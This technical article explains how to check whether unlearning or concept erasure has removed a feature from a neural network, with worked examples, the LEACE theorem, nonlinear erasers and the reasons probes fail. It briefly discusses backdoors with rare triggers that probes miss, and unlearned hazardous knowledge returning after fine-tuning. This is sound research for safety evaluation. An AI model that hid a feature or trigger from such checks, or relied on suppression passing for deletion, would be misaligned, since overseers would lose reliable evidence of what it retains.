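# Checking whether training has removed a feature from a neural network, and what a failed probe can show

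## What does it mean to remove a feature from a network?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, which are set during training. Developers sometimes want to remove something a network acquired in training, such as one person's records, a copyrighted character, knowledge of hazardous chemistry, or a hidden trigger that an attacker planted in the data. Networks have no equivalent of a database's delete command, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that nobody can cleanly locate one piece of information in the weights and take it out. Developers instead train the network further or edit it, then have to check whether the unwanted thing is gone or just no longer appears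 in the outputs. Much of the difficulty is that "gone" can mean at least seven different things.

### Activations, features and probes

For a given input, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers called its activation, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, such as a photograph containing a dog's snout or a sentence being in French. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues worked with the idea that features correspond to directions in activation space. On this view, the activation is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by its strength. They thought this was the natural format for a network built mostly from linear operations, but they offered three definitions of "feature" without settling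 on one.

A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap. This is superposition, and two dimensions are enough to show it. Let three features A, B and C have directions that point to the corners of a triangle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

We read a feature off an activation by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results. An input with only A present gives the activation (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. Many networks follow this step with a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The readings then become 1, 0 and 0, which match the input exactly. When A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read only 0.5. When all three are present, the directions cancel to (0, 0), the same activation that an empty input gives. The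 arrangement therefore works well only when features are sparse, so they seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on sparse features and got this triangle, among other shapes.

A probe is a separately trained classifier that predicts a feature from activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers and compares it with a threshold. In the example, a linear probe for A could use the first number alone and output "present" whenever it exceeds 0.25. That rule is right for seven of the eight on/off combinations of the three features. It fails when all three are on, and no other probe could separate that case from the empty input. Nonlinear probes, such as small networks or collections of decision trees, can draw more complicated boundaries. A common score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative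 one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Setting the first number to zero removes A. If A occurs independently of B and C, no probe can then find it in this layer. But B alone now gives (0, 0.87), so its reading falls from 1 to 0.75. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) states the general rule that if the cosine between two directions is ρ, removing one leaves the other with 1 − ρ² of its squared length. In the triangle, ρ is −0.5, which gives the 0.75 above. For two features in exactly opposite directions, ρ is −1, and removing one destroys the other. When features overlap like this, training can do less damage to the others by leaving an unwanted feature in place and blocking it later in the network.

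### How developers intervene

Developers apply a sparsity penalty during training by adding a term to the loss (the number that training minimises) that grows with the sum of the absolute activations. Elhage and colleagues could eliminate superposition in their toy networks this way, but the loss was higher. They interpreted the effect as removing the features whose importance falls below some threshold.

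Unlearning changes a model after training. It starts from a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and usually a retain set, the data whose influence should be kept. The term covers very different operations. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, list methods that lower the probability of chosen outputs, scramble the activations on chosen inputs, overwrite one fact with another, teach the model to refuse, or leave the weights unchanged and filter the model's inputs and outputs. The survey *SoK* (2025) distinguishes methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant only to keep the model from expressing it.

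Concept erasure edits the activations so that a chosen class of predictors cannot recover a concept from them. The INLP method projects out one direction after another. LEACE uses a closed-form formula to compute the smallest linear change that prevents every linear predictor from recovering the concept.

Fine-tuning that discourages a behaviour continues training with a loss that penalises it. For a language model, this may mean rewarding refusals over answers. Samanta and colleagues trained small networks and added the square of one unwanted output to the loss.

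### Why a silent output is not enough

Suppose a classifier recognises handwritten digits and its owner must make it forget the digit 3. From the activation h of its last hidden layer, the network computes a score for each digit, w·h + b, with a separate set of weights w for each digit, and answers with the highest-scoring one. If the owner deletes the weights for 3, the network can never answer "3", so its accuracy on images of threes is zero. It therefore passes the kind of test that Yoon and colleagues found to be the most common in work on language models. But every hidden layer still computes what it did before, and anyone who trains new weights for 3 on h can make the network recognise threes again.

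*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) included this trick among 14 methods for forgetting a digit. Almost all of them reduced accuracy on the forgotten digit to 0.6% or less, so the methods could not be distinguished by their outputs. They could be distinguished with probes, since every probe scored the same on the network with the deleted unit as on the original. The same team proved that no score computed from outputs alone can establish whether the feature has been removed.

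Deleting a unit is a deliberately crude case, but methods that developers seriously propose can have nearly the same effect. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that image classifiers treated with the unlearning method SCRUB had 0% accuracy on the forgotten class at the output, while a linear probe on their hidden activations still reached about 75%. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) attributes this gap in language models to their architecture. The decoder, which turns hidden states into words, can let very little information leak out, but how much remains encoded depends on the layers before it, whatever the decoder does.

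*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two cases. A feature is suppressed if intermediate layers still encode it but the output masks it, and deleted if no layer encodes it. Whether a feature counts as deleted therefore depends on the test for "encodes", so a claim of deletion must state which test it uses.

### Seven claims behind one word

Someone who reports that a network has lost a feature may mean any of the following, listed roughly from easiest to hardest to establish.

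1. The output is silent: on a stated set of test inputs, the model no longer shows the feature.
2. No linear probe finds the feature at one layer. In the strict form, linear guardedness, no linear predictor does better than a constant guess under any convex loss, a family that includes the usual error measures for training classifiers.
3. No probe of a stated class finds the feature at any layer.
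4. The model does not use the feature: altering its internal trace leaves the outputs as they were.
5. A small amount of fine-tuning does not bring the feature back.
6. The model matches a retrained reference, which is a model trained from scratch without the forget set, within some tolerance on a stated measure.
7. The influence of the data is exactly deleted.

The last claim has a precise form. Training involves chance, since the starting weights and the order of the examples vary, so the definition compares distributions. Write Train(D) for the random model that comes from dataset D, and F for the forget set. Unlearning is exact if its result has the same distribution as Train(D without F). The common approximate version allows two small numbers ε and δ: for every set S of possible models,

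P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in S) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. With both numbers at zero this is exact deletion again.

Some of these claims imply others. If deletion is exact, the network matches the retrained reference in distribution on every measure. Fine-tuning also brings the feature back no faster than in a model that never saw the data, because two identically distributed models respond identically to any later intervention. The claim about every layer implies the claim about one layer if the stated class includes linear probes. If the class includes the network's own later layers, the every-layer claim also implies silence and non-use, because those layers read the activation too.

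Most other inferences between these claims fail. Deleting the output unit makes the network silent about the feature, but none of the claims about probes becomes true. A silent network may also still use the feature. As Bogen and colleagues observe, a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman. Calling a network silent also requires a criterion for how small or uninformative its output must be. In one group of networks that Samanta and colleagues trained, the penalty shrank the unwanted output about twentyfold, but the output still ranked inputs about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.851 against 0.853.

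A feature that a linear probe can't find at one layer may still be detectable at the next. Bhattacharjee and colleagues edited a layer so that a linear probe there could explain only 1.4% of the variance in whether an input belonged to the forgotten class. One layer later the figure was 46%, because the nonlinear step in between had put the remaining information in a form that a linear probe could detect. Other kinds of probe can also succeed where a linear probe fails. Samanta and colleagues found networks in which linear probes scored 0.508, close to guessing, while decision trees on the same activations scored 0.718.

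A network may not use a feature even when a probe can decode it perfectly. Suppose a hidden layer carries the feature but connects to the output through weights of exactly zero. The model doesn't use the feature, but any suitable probe finds it, and a few steps of fine-tuning on those weights can make the model use it again. Unlearning in language models is often similarly easy to reverse. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) collects studies in which hazardous knowledge returned after fine-tuning on a small amount of data, in some cases harmless and unrelated data.

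The two claims about a retrained model do not guarantee that the feature disappears from its output. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* with a forget set of two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still recognises the two circles, because the retain set contains plenty of others, but it fails on the star. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a telephone number, which a model may produce even after its developers have removed every training example that contained it. For the same reason, a probe may well find a forgotten class in a network that was never trained on it.

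Retraining a model without a class may not remove the features for that class unless the retraining starts from scratch. Jang and colleagues retrained an image model from a broadly pretrained checkpoint, leaving out one class. The model's accuracy on that class was 0%, but it rose to between 96% and nearly 100%, depending on the layer, when they restored selected internal features. Those features came from the pretraining, and the retraining had not removed them.

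A match with the reference does not prove exact deletion. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show that training with or without the unwanted example can lead to the same weights. Each training step moves the weights by an average over a small batch of examples, and a different batch, without the unwanted example, can give almost the same average. Replacing the batches throughout gives a plausible training record that reaches the same weights without the example. They conclude that exact deletion is a property of the procedure, so an auditor has to inspect the procedure and cannot establish deletion from the finished model alone.

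A developer's purpose determines how strong a claim of removal they need. Yoon and colleagues grant that stopping the model from outputting information can be enough when the only danger is that users extract it through a fixed interface. This is not enough if others can fine-tune the model, and a legal request to erase personal data may not concern outputs.

### A feature, a piece of knowledge, a capability

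The meaning of these claims also depends on what is being removed. A feature is something the network represents, such as whether a question is about viruses. A piece of knowledge is a particular fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A capability is something the model can do with some prompt, some tool or a little more training, regardless of which features it uses.

It is hard to say where one piece of knowledge ends and another begins. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget the fact about Paris should also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. Capabilities are even harder to separate because, Barez and colleagues argue, they arise from combining many pieces of knowledge. A model without knowledge of a particular security exploit may work it out from basic programming concepts. Yoon and colleagues also describe a model trained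 on mathematical solutions that its developers had no right to use, which can refuse every problem in that set and still keep the better reasoning it gained from them.

A model can also represent and recognise dangerous requests without being able to fulfil them. Elhage and colleagues expected any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too, so they doubted that the absence of a "deceptive behaviour" feature was quite the right thing to look for. They thought it more useful to show that such features play no part in particular computations.

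*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a standard for capabilities, which is that restoring a removed capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes a recent attempt at removal that searched for the directions in activation space that support a capability and edited them. The edit slowed recovery, but strong enough retraining partly restored the capability. The natural model for comparison is what *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) calls an oracle model, trained on the same data after perfect filtering of everything directly related to the capability. Such filtering requires a list of the relevant data, and Triantafillou and colleagues concede that in practice developers may be unable to specify every example of a behaviour.

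## What is proved when no linear probe can find a feature?

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can find a feature at a given layer if and only if the average activation there is the same with the feature as without it. Developers can easily check this condition and can use a formula to make it true. However, a feature can leave the averages equal and still be present in the activations in other ways.

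### Training and scoring a linear probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on inputs with known labels, records the activation h at one layer for each input, and sets some inputs aside for testing. The network's own weights stay fixed. The usual linear probe is logistic regression, which turns an activation into a probability that the feature is present:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

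Training sets the weights w and the offset b to minimise the average log loss. The loss on an input is −log p if the input has the feature and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't, so a confident wrong answer adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one.

A simpler probe, difference-of-means, needs no optimisation. Its direction w is the average activation for inputs with the feature minus the average for inputs without it. This probe can work less well than logistic regression, as a four-point dataset from Belrose and colleagues illustrates. Inputs with the feature give the activations (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and inputs without it give (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so w is (0, 2) and the probe uses only the second number. It gives (−1, 0) and (1, 0) the same score, and its AUROC is 0.875. Logistic regression can learn to subtract the first number from the second, which gives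 1 for both inputs with the feature and −1 for both without it, so its AUROC is 1.

A probe has to be scored on held-out inputs, since one with hundreds of weights can fit accidents of its training data. Related inputs also have to go on the same side of the split between training and held-out data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with photographs of celebrities, keeping all pictures of one person on the same side. Otherwise a probe could score well by recognising the person. Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. If 53.7% of a set of biographies are about men, a probe that always predicts "man" is right 53.7% of the time. AUROC avoids this problem because uninformative scores get 0.5 whatever the balance of the classes.

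### The theorem and its proof

Let x be an activation, z a label that is 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and q the share of inputs with z = 1. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two scores is never more than the average of the two losses. Log loss and squared error are both convex. Linear guardedness means that no linear predictor of z from x beats the best constant guess under any convex loss. Belrose and colleagues proved that it holds exactly when the classes have the same mean activation, and also exactly when every component of x has zero covariance with z. Their theorem covers any number of classes, but the argument is shortest for two.

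Suppose first that both class means equal μ, and take any linear score s(x) = w·x + b. By convexity, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at that class's average score, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. The average score is w·μ + b in both classes, so for any convex loss L

E[L(s(x), z)] ≥ q·L(w·μ + b, 1) + (1 − q)·L(w·μ + b, 0).

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs the constant w·μ + b for every input. So for every linear predictor, there is a constant predictor that does at least as well.

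Now suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant. It is enough to consider log loss, for which the best constant guess is p = q. This guess corresponds to w = 0. If no other w does better, the slope of the expected loss with respect to w must be zero at that point. The slope is

E[(q − z)·x] = −Cov(x, z) = −q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the means with and without the feature. Since q(1 − q) is positive whenever both classes occur, the slope vanishes only if the means coincide. The same line also proves the equivalence with zero covariance.

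On guarded activations, the difference-of-means direction is the zero vector, so a probe that uses it gives every input the same score. Logistic regression trained to its optimum also returns the same probability for every input. As He and colleagues point out, its AUROC on those activations is then exactly 0.5 by construction.

### A formula that equalises the means

The theorem also indicates how to erase a feature from a layer: apply a transformation that removes its covariance with the label. Many transformations do this, including one that sets every activation to zero. Among linear maps with an added constant, LEACE is the one that does so with the smallest mean squared change to the activations:

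r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

The product is easiest to read from right to left. Subtracting the overall mean μ centres the activation. The matrix W then whitens it, stretching and rotating the space so that the activations have variance 1 in every direction. P projects onto the directions that covary with the label after whitening, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The result is the part of the activation that carries the label linearly, and the formula subtracts it from x.

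With a two-valued label there is only one such direction, and the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − d · [d·Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [d·Σ⁻¹d],

where d = μ₁ − μ₀ and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations (assumed invertible). Each activation moves along the difference of means, by an amount that depends on a weighted sum of its numbers with weights Σ⁻¹d. In the four-point dataset, these weights are proportional to (−1, 1). The weighted sum is then the second number minus the first, and LEACE subtracts it from the second number. The points (1, 2) and (1, 0) both move to (1, 1), while (−1, 0) and (−1, −2) both move to (−1, −1). Nothing about the feature remains.

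Setting the second number to zero would also equalise the means. An earlier method, mean projection, does this by deleting the difference-of-means direction, and the theorem implies that it too guarantees linear guardedness. But its mean squared change on the four points is 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. LEACE changes the points less because it keeps the part of the second number that the first number predicts.

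Belrose and colleagues tested the LEACE formula on last-layer activations from BERT, an early language model, for short biographies labeled by gender and profession. After they erased gender, logistic regression could predict it no better than chance, while accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they erased part of speech instead, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

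### Equal means with the feature intact

The four-point dataset is unusual because equalising the means removed everything. The opposite case needs only two numbers, a and b, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The feature is present when a and b differ, so it is their exclusive-or (XOR).

| Activation (a, b) | Feature | Is a + b above 0.5? | \|a − b\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | absent | no | 0 |
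| (0, 1) | present | yes | 1 |
| (1, 0) | present | yes | 1 |
| (1, 1) | absent | yes | 0 |

The mean activation is (0.5, 0.5) both with and without the feature. The layer therefore linearly guards the feature, logistic regression returns a probability of 0.5 for all four points, and LEACE leaves the activations unchanged because they have no covariance with the feature. Yet the two numbers, a and b, determine the feature. A network with two hidden units can compute |a − b| as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), which classifies all four points correctly.

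A linear rule can also beat chance here. The rule "present if a + b is above 0.5" is right for three points out of four, while a constant guess is right for only two. This doesn't contradict the theorem about linear predictors, which requires a convex loss, because accuracy is not convex. Accuracy counts a near miss and a gross error equally, whereas log loss penalizes the gross error more. The score a + b − 0.5 is on the correct side of zero by 0.5 for three of the points and on the wrong side by 1.5 for (1, 1). If distances on the wrong side count as negative, the four sum to zero, as they must for any linear score when the classes are equally common and have the same mean. The average log loss of this score is 0.78, worse than the 0.69 of a constant guess. Training on log loss would therefore never arrive at this rule, but someone could choose it by hand or find it by searching for the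 most accurate threshold.

AUROC is not a convex loss either, and He and colleagues warn that it can differ from 0.5 for some linear scores even when the means are equal. Suppose a layer outputs a single number, which is always 0 without the feature. With the feature, it is 1 with probability 2/3 and −2 with probability 1/3. Both means are 0, but an input with the feature gets a higher number than one without it two times in three, so the AUROC is 0.67.

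### What the guarantee covers

Linear guardedness is a property of one layer, one label and one distribution of inputs, for linear predictors with convex losses. If any of these changes, a probe may be able to find the feature again.

Erasure can be incomplete on new inputs even when they are of the same kind as the old ones. LEACE equalises the class means on the data used to fit it, but these only estimate the means on new data. In an experiment by He and colleagues on CelebA, about 200,000 face photographs labelled for attributes such as smiling, they computed activations with four frozen image models and erased one attribute at a time. They averaged the results over 85 pairs of an attribute to erase and an attribute to keep. On the fitting data, the linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in every case. On photographs of new people, linear probes reached 0.538 to 0.554, depending on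 the image model, and small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. A score of 0.5 on the fitting data is therefore no evidence of erasure, because the LEACE formula guarantees it. For a strong feature, the squared gap between the means on new data grows with the ratio of dimensions to fitting examples, so larger layers need more data.

The guarantee may also fail within a subgroup of the data it was fitted to. He and colleagues erased the presence of a chest tube from activations for 19,237 chest X-rays while trying to keep the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. If a linear score averaged 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, whether or not there was a tube, it would average 0.88 over the images with a tube and 0.11 over the rest. But guardedness requires these averages to be equal. The score can meet that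 requirement and stay informative about the diagnosis only if tubes shift it among patients with the same diagnosis. If the shift is the same for both diagnoses and the gap of 1 between them remains, images with a tube must score 0.77 lower than images without one that share their diagnosis.

He and colleagues proved the general result that if the label to erase and the label to keep are associated, and the activations still predict the second one linearly, then linear guardedness over the whole population rules out linear guardedness within each group. In their X-ray data, logistic regression that also received the diagnosis could still rank images by tube status slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 in the two groups, even on the data used to fit LEACE. A neural network reached 0.771 within the groups on new patients. Erasure also made the diagnosis harder to predict,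 lowering a linear probe's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.731.

The same problem may explain a result in the biography experiment. LEACE at first reduced the gender gap from 0.198 to 0.084, where the gap is the difference between women and men in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly. When Belrose and colleagues retrained the profession classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158, although gender was still linearly guarded. The average activations for women and men were equal over all biographies, but they could still differ within a profession, such as among nurses.

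A guarantee for one layer doesn't extend to later layers, since the next layer may compute |a − b| or something similar. Belrose and colleagues note that a second classifier can recover the erased label even from the probabilities that a linear classifier with several classes outputs. To cover a whole network, they proposed concept scrubbing, which fits LEACE to the first layer, passes the erased activations to the second, fits LEACE there, and continues through the last layer. The order matters because erasure at one layer changes the inputs to every later one.

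Belrose and colleagues used this procedure to remove linearly encoded information about parts of speech from several language models. The loss of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.62. This is good evidence that the model relied on linearly encoded parts of speech, though the size of the effect depends on the erasure method, since a cruder one raised the loss to 3.16. The model may still have had access to parts of speech after the erasure, because each block of the network is nonlinear and could recover a label that no linear probe can find in the activations. They suggested applying such erasure during training, but left open whether a network would then learn to encode the concept in a completely nonlinear form.

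### Erasers aimed at nonlinear predictors

One remedy is to erase the feature for nonlinear predictors as well. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that this can't be done tractably for every nonlinear predictor without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data arise. In the worst case, the activations could contain the feature in encrypted form. Two methods from 2026 nevertheless come close to erasing features this thoroughly on standard datasets, judging by the probes tried so far.

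Both replace covariance with a broader measure of dependence. In the XOR example, neither a nor b covaries with the feature, but (a − b)² does. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) adds up the squared covariances between functions of the activation and functions of the label, over a large family of smooth functions. For a suitable family, HSIC is zero exactly when the activation and the label are statistically independent, in which case no predictor can beat a constant guess.

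*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, a method that minimises this measure in rounds. Each round first trains a small network to transform the activations so that HSIC with the unwanted label falls while HSIC with the original activations stays high. If labels for the main task are available, the training also keeps HSIC with them high. A second step finds functions of the transformed activations that carry useful information but do not covary with the unwanted label. The values of these functions are the input to the next round.

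They tested Obliviator on the biographies and on two sets of tweets, in which the unwanted label was African-American or Standard American English, a proxy for race. To measure how much information about the unwanted label remained, they trained ten probes and reported the highest accuracy. Three were neural networks with two hidden layers, and seven were support vector machines (SVMs) with curved boundaries of varying smoothness. Obliviator brought this accuracy close to the majority baseline on all three datasets. The best earlier method left it 12 to 14 points above the baseline on a version of BERT fine-tuned for the main task, and 8 to 12 points above on the original BERT.

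Using more than one kind of probe was important. In a trial with a simpler eraser, the neural-network probes predicted gender no better than chance, while one SVM reached about 80%. The neural networks matched the SVM after Akbari and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions, so the information had been there and the networks had failed to learn it.

How much erasing a feature harms the main task depends heavily on how strongly the two are correlated. Akbari and colleagues varied this correlation in tweets labelled as happy or sad. When half the tweets in each class were in African-American English, erasing dialect until it could be predicted with only 55% accuracy lowered the accuracy on sentiment only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, the same degree of erasure lowered it from 72.4% to 57.8%.

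*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) presents a method that loses less of the other information in an activation. An encoder compresses the activation into a code, and a decoder reconstructs the activation from the code and the unwanted label. The two are trained to minimize the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between code and label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code can omit it without making the reconstruction worse. The paper proves that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is exactly independent of the label, then the code retains all the other information in the activation. The proof assumes that this other information is itself independent of the label, which is unrealistic for gender and profession. Training on a finite sample also doesn't guarantee perfect reconstruction or exact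 independence.

On BERT activations for the biographies, their method reduced the accuracy of gender probes to about 56%, compared with a majority baseline of 53.7%. Profession accuracy fell from 80.5% to about 74%. In their comparison, Obliviator reduced gender accuracy to the same level but left profession accuracy at only about 56%, or 61% when it could use the profession labels. They reported the best of five training runs for every method, so a typical run may do worse. Erasure was less complete on activations from a LLaMA model, where probes still predicted gender with about 63% accuracy.

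The main probe in these tests was a neural network with five hidden layers. Simai and colleagues also tried three other kinds of probe on the erased BERT activations, and these predicted the unwanted label with the following accuracies.

| Dataset and unwanted label | Majority baseline | Four-layer network | SVM | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 53.7% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.8% |
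| Tweets labelled by sentiment, dialect | 63.1% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 62.4% |
| Tweets labelled by mention of another user, dialect | 50.1% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.3% |

Most of these figures are within about three points of the baseline. In the last row, however, the nearest-neighbour probe, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples, scored seven points above the baseline and did better than the neural network.

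Simai and colleagues then tested for independence without training a probe. They computed the HSIC between the erased codes and the dialect labels and compared it with its values under 500 random shuffles of the labels. If the codes and labels were independent, about one test in twenty would be positive by chance, whatever the sample size. With 1,000 tweets per test, none of the 20 tests on either dataset was positive. With 5,000, 13 of 20 were positive on the mention data and 10 of 20 on the sentiment data. The codes still depended on dialect, but so weakly that detecting the dependence took thousands of tweets.

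## How can a probe fail when the information is still there?

A network can keep using information that a probe no longer finds in its activations. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied versions of the language model RoBERTa that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They applied the erasure method INLP to the activations that feed the output head, with the correct answer as the feature to remove. In one version, the accuracy of linear probes on the answer fell from 78% to 41%, yet the head still answered 78.2% of the questions correctly from the altered activations, down from 79.8%. RoBERTa's usual head includes a nonlinear step, so it may rely on a form of the answer that a linear probe misses. But in another version, the same procedure lowered the model's accuracy by 16.5 points.

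### Present information and usable information

The standard measure of how much an activation R reveals about a feature T is their mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the feature in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left once R is known. The measure, due to Claude Shannon, puts no limit on how much computation it takes to get from R to T. If every input has its own activation, R identifies the input and so carries everything the input carries about T. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, concluded that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence. They had to assume that no two sentences share an activation.

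*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that assumption for most current language models, those that are transformers reading text from left to right, by showing that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. For any two different prompts, let h(θ) be the squared distance between these activations, as a function of the weights θ. Every component of the network is real-analytic, a special type of smooth function, so h is too. The zeros of such a function either fill the whole space of weights or have zero volume. Some weights separate the two prompts, so the zeros of h have zero volume, and random starting weights give the prompts the same activation with probability zero. Training does not create collisions either, because a training step almost never flattens a region of weights with volume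 into one without. Since there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all of them at once.

The team also compared 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same activation in any model or layer they tested. Their algorithm, SIPIT, rebuilds a prompt one token at a time by trying candidates until the activation matches. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. It needs the activations at every position, and efficient recovery from the last position alone remains an open problem.

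The theorem has exceptions, but they require special weights or components. If two words have exactly the same embedding (the vector that enters the first layer), no later layer can distinguish them. The triangle of three features that cancel to (0, 0) is a similar coincidence, because almost any small change to the directions would separate the full input from the empty one. The proof also doesn't cover weights rounded to a few bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in rounded models, but *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports that the separation between activations can shrink substantially with long prompts and aggressive rounding.

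The activations therefore almost always contain information about any given feature of the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues write that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". But the same result makes Shannon information useless as a test of removal. A question determines its correct answer, so an activation that identifies the question also determines the answer, even in an untrained network with random weights.

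Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore restrict the observer to a chosen family V of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Let f[x](y) be the probability that predictor f assigns to outcome y when it receives x. Then

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V can reach,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

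where H_V(Y) is the lowest average for predictors that ignore x. They call I_V the V-information. If V contains every possible predictor, it equals the mutual information. If V is logistic regression and the feature is either present or absent, it is zero exactly when the two class means coincide, by the theorem about linear guardedness. In the XOR example, the activation (a, b) has 0 bits of V-information about the feature for logistic regression and 1 bit for networks with two hidden units.

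Computation can increase V-information, though it can't increase Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same Shannon information as the plain text but is almost useless to a reader without the key. Decryption makes the information usable. A layer that computes |a − b| does the same for a linear probe, raising the V-information from 0 bits to 1.

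### Why a probe misses a feature

The most familiar cause is a nonlinear code. A 2026 puzzle in AI safety contains a small text classifier with eight yes-or-no outputs, such as whether a text mentions food or a country. On a hidden layer of 64 numbers, linear probes for seven of the features reached AUROCs of at least 0.995. The linear probe for "country" scored 0.487, although a small neural network on the same activations scored 0.987. The classifier had put "food" and "country" on nearly the same axis. The position t along this axis is positive if the text mentions food and negative if it doesn't, and it is close to zero if the text mentions a country. Some invented values show the effect:

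| The text mentions | t | t² |
|---|---|---|
| food only | 2 | 4 |
| food and a country | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| a country only | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| neither | −2 | 4 |

The average of t is zero both with and without a country, so a linear probe on t learns nothing about countries. The rule "t² is below 1", however, is right in all four cases. In the real classifier, the squared position alone predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976. The two features were statistically independent in the data, so the classifier was storing two separate facts on one axis.

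A probe can also fail because it reads activations from the wrong part of the network. The bottom layer of ELMo, an early language model, gives a word the same activation in every sentence. Pimentel and colleagues mention two sentences in which "love" has different roles. It is the subject of "love is blind" and the object of "greed can blind love". No probe on the bottom-layer activation of "love" can distinguish these uses. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained probes to name the grammatical relation between two words. Accuracy was 80.9% at the bottom layer, 94.0% at the next and 92.8% at the top.

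A probe can also fail because it reads the wrong token. In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at a word can't depend on anything that comes later, so the activation at "bank" in "the bank of the river" can't reflect the word "river". In *attention probes*, the research group EleutherAI describes the two common choices for a whole text, using the last token or averaging over all tokens. Averaging can make a feature harder to detect. If one token in a hundred carries the signal and every token adds independent noise, averaging divides the signal by 100 but the noise only by 10. EleutherAI proposes a probe that learns how much weight to give each position.

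A probe can fail because the feature is inactive on the probe's data. A backdoor that responds to one rare phrase doesn't show up in the activations for texts without that phrase. If the phrase occurs in one document in 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 documents has a 61% chance of containing no examples. A developer who knows the phrase can write examples, but someone looking for an unknown backdoor can't. Similarly, questions meant to trigger hazardous knowledge may not activate it if the model can answer them by common sense.

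A linear probe can also miss a feature it could otherwise find if it has too few training examples. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and the feature shifts the mean by 1 along a single direction. The best linear probe is right 69% of the time. A difference-of-means probe trained on 100 inputs with the feature and 100 without has to estimate the shift in every dimension. The combined estimation error has a length of √(2 × 4,096 / 100), or about 9, compared with 1 for the true shift, so the expected accuracy is only about 52%. With 10,000 inputs of each kind, it rises to about 64%.

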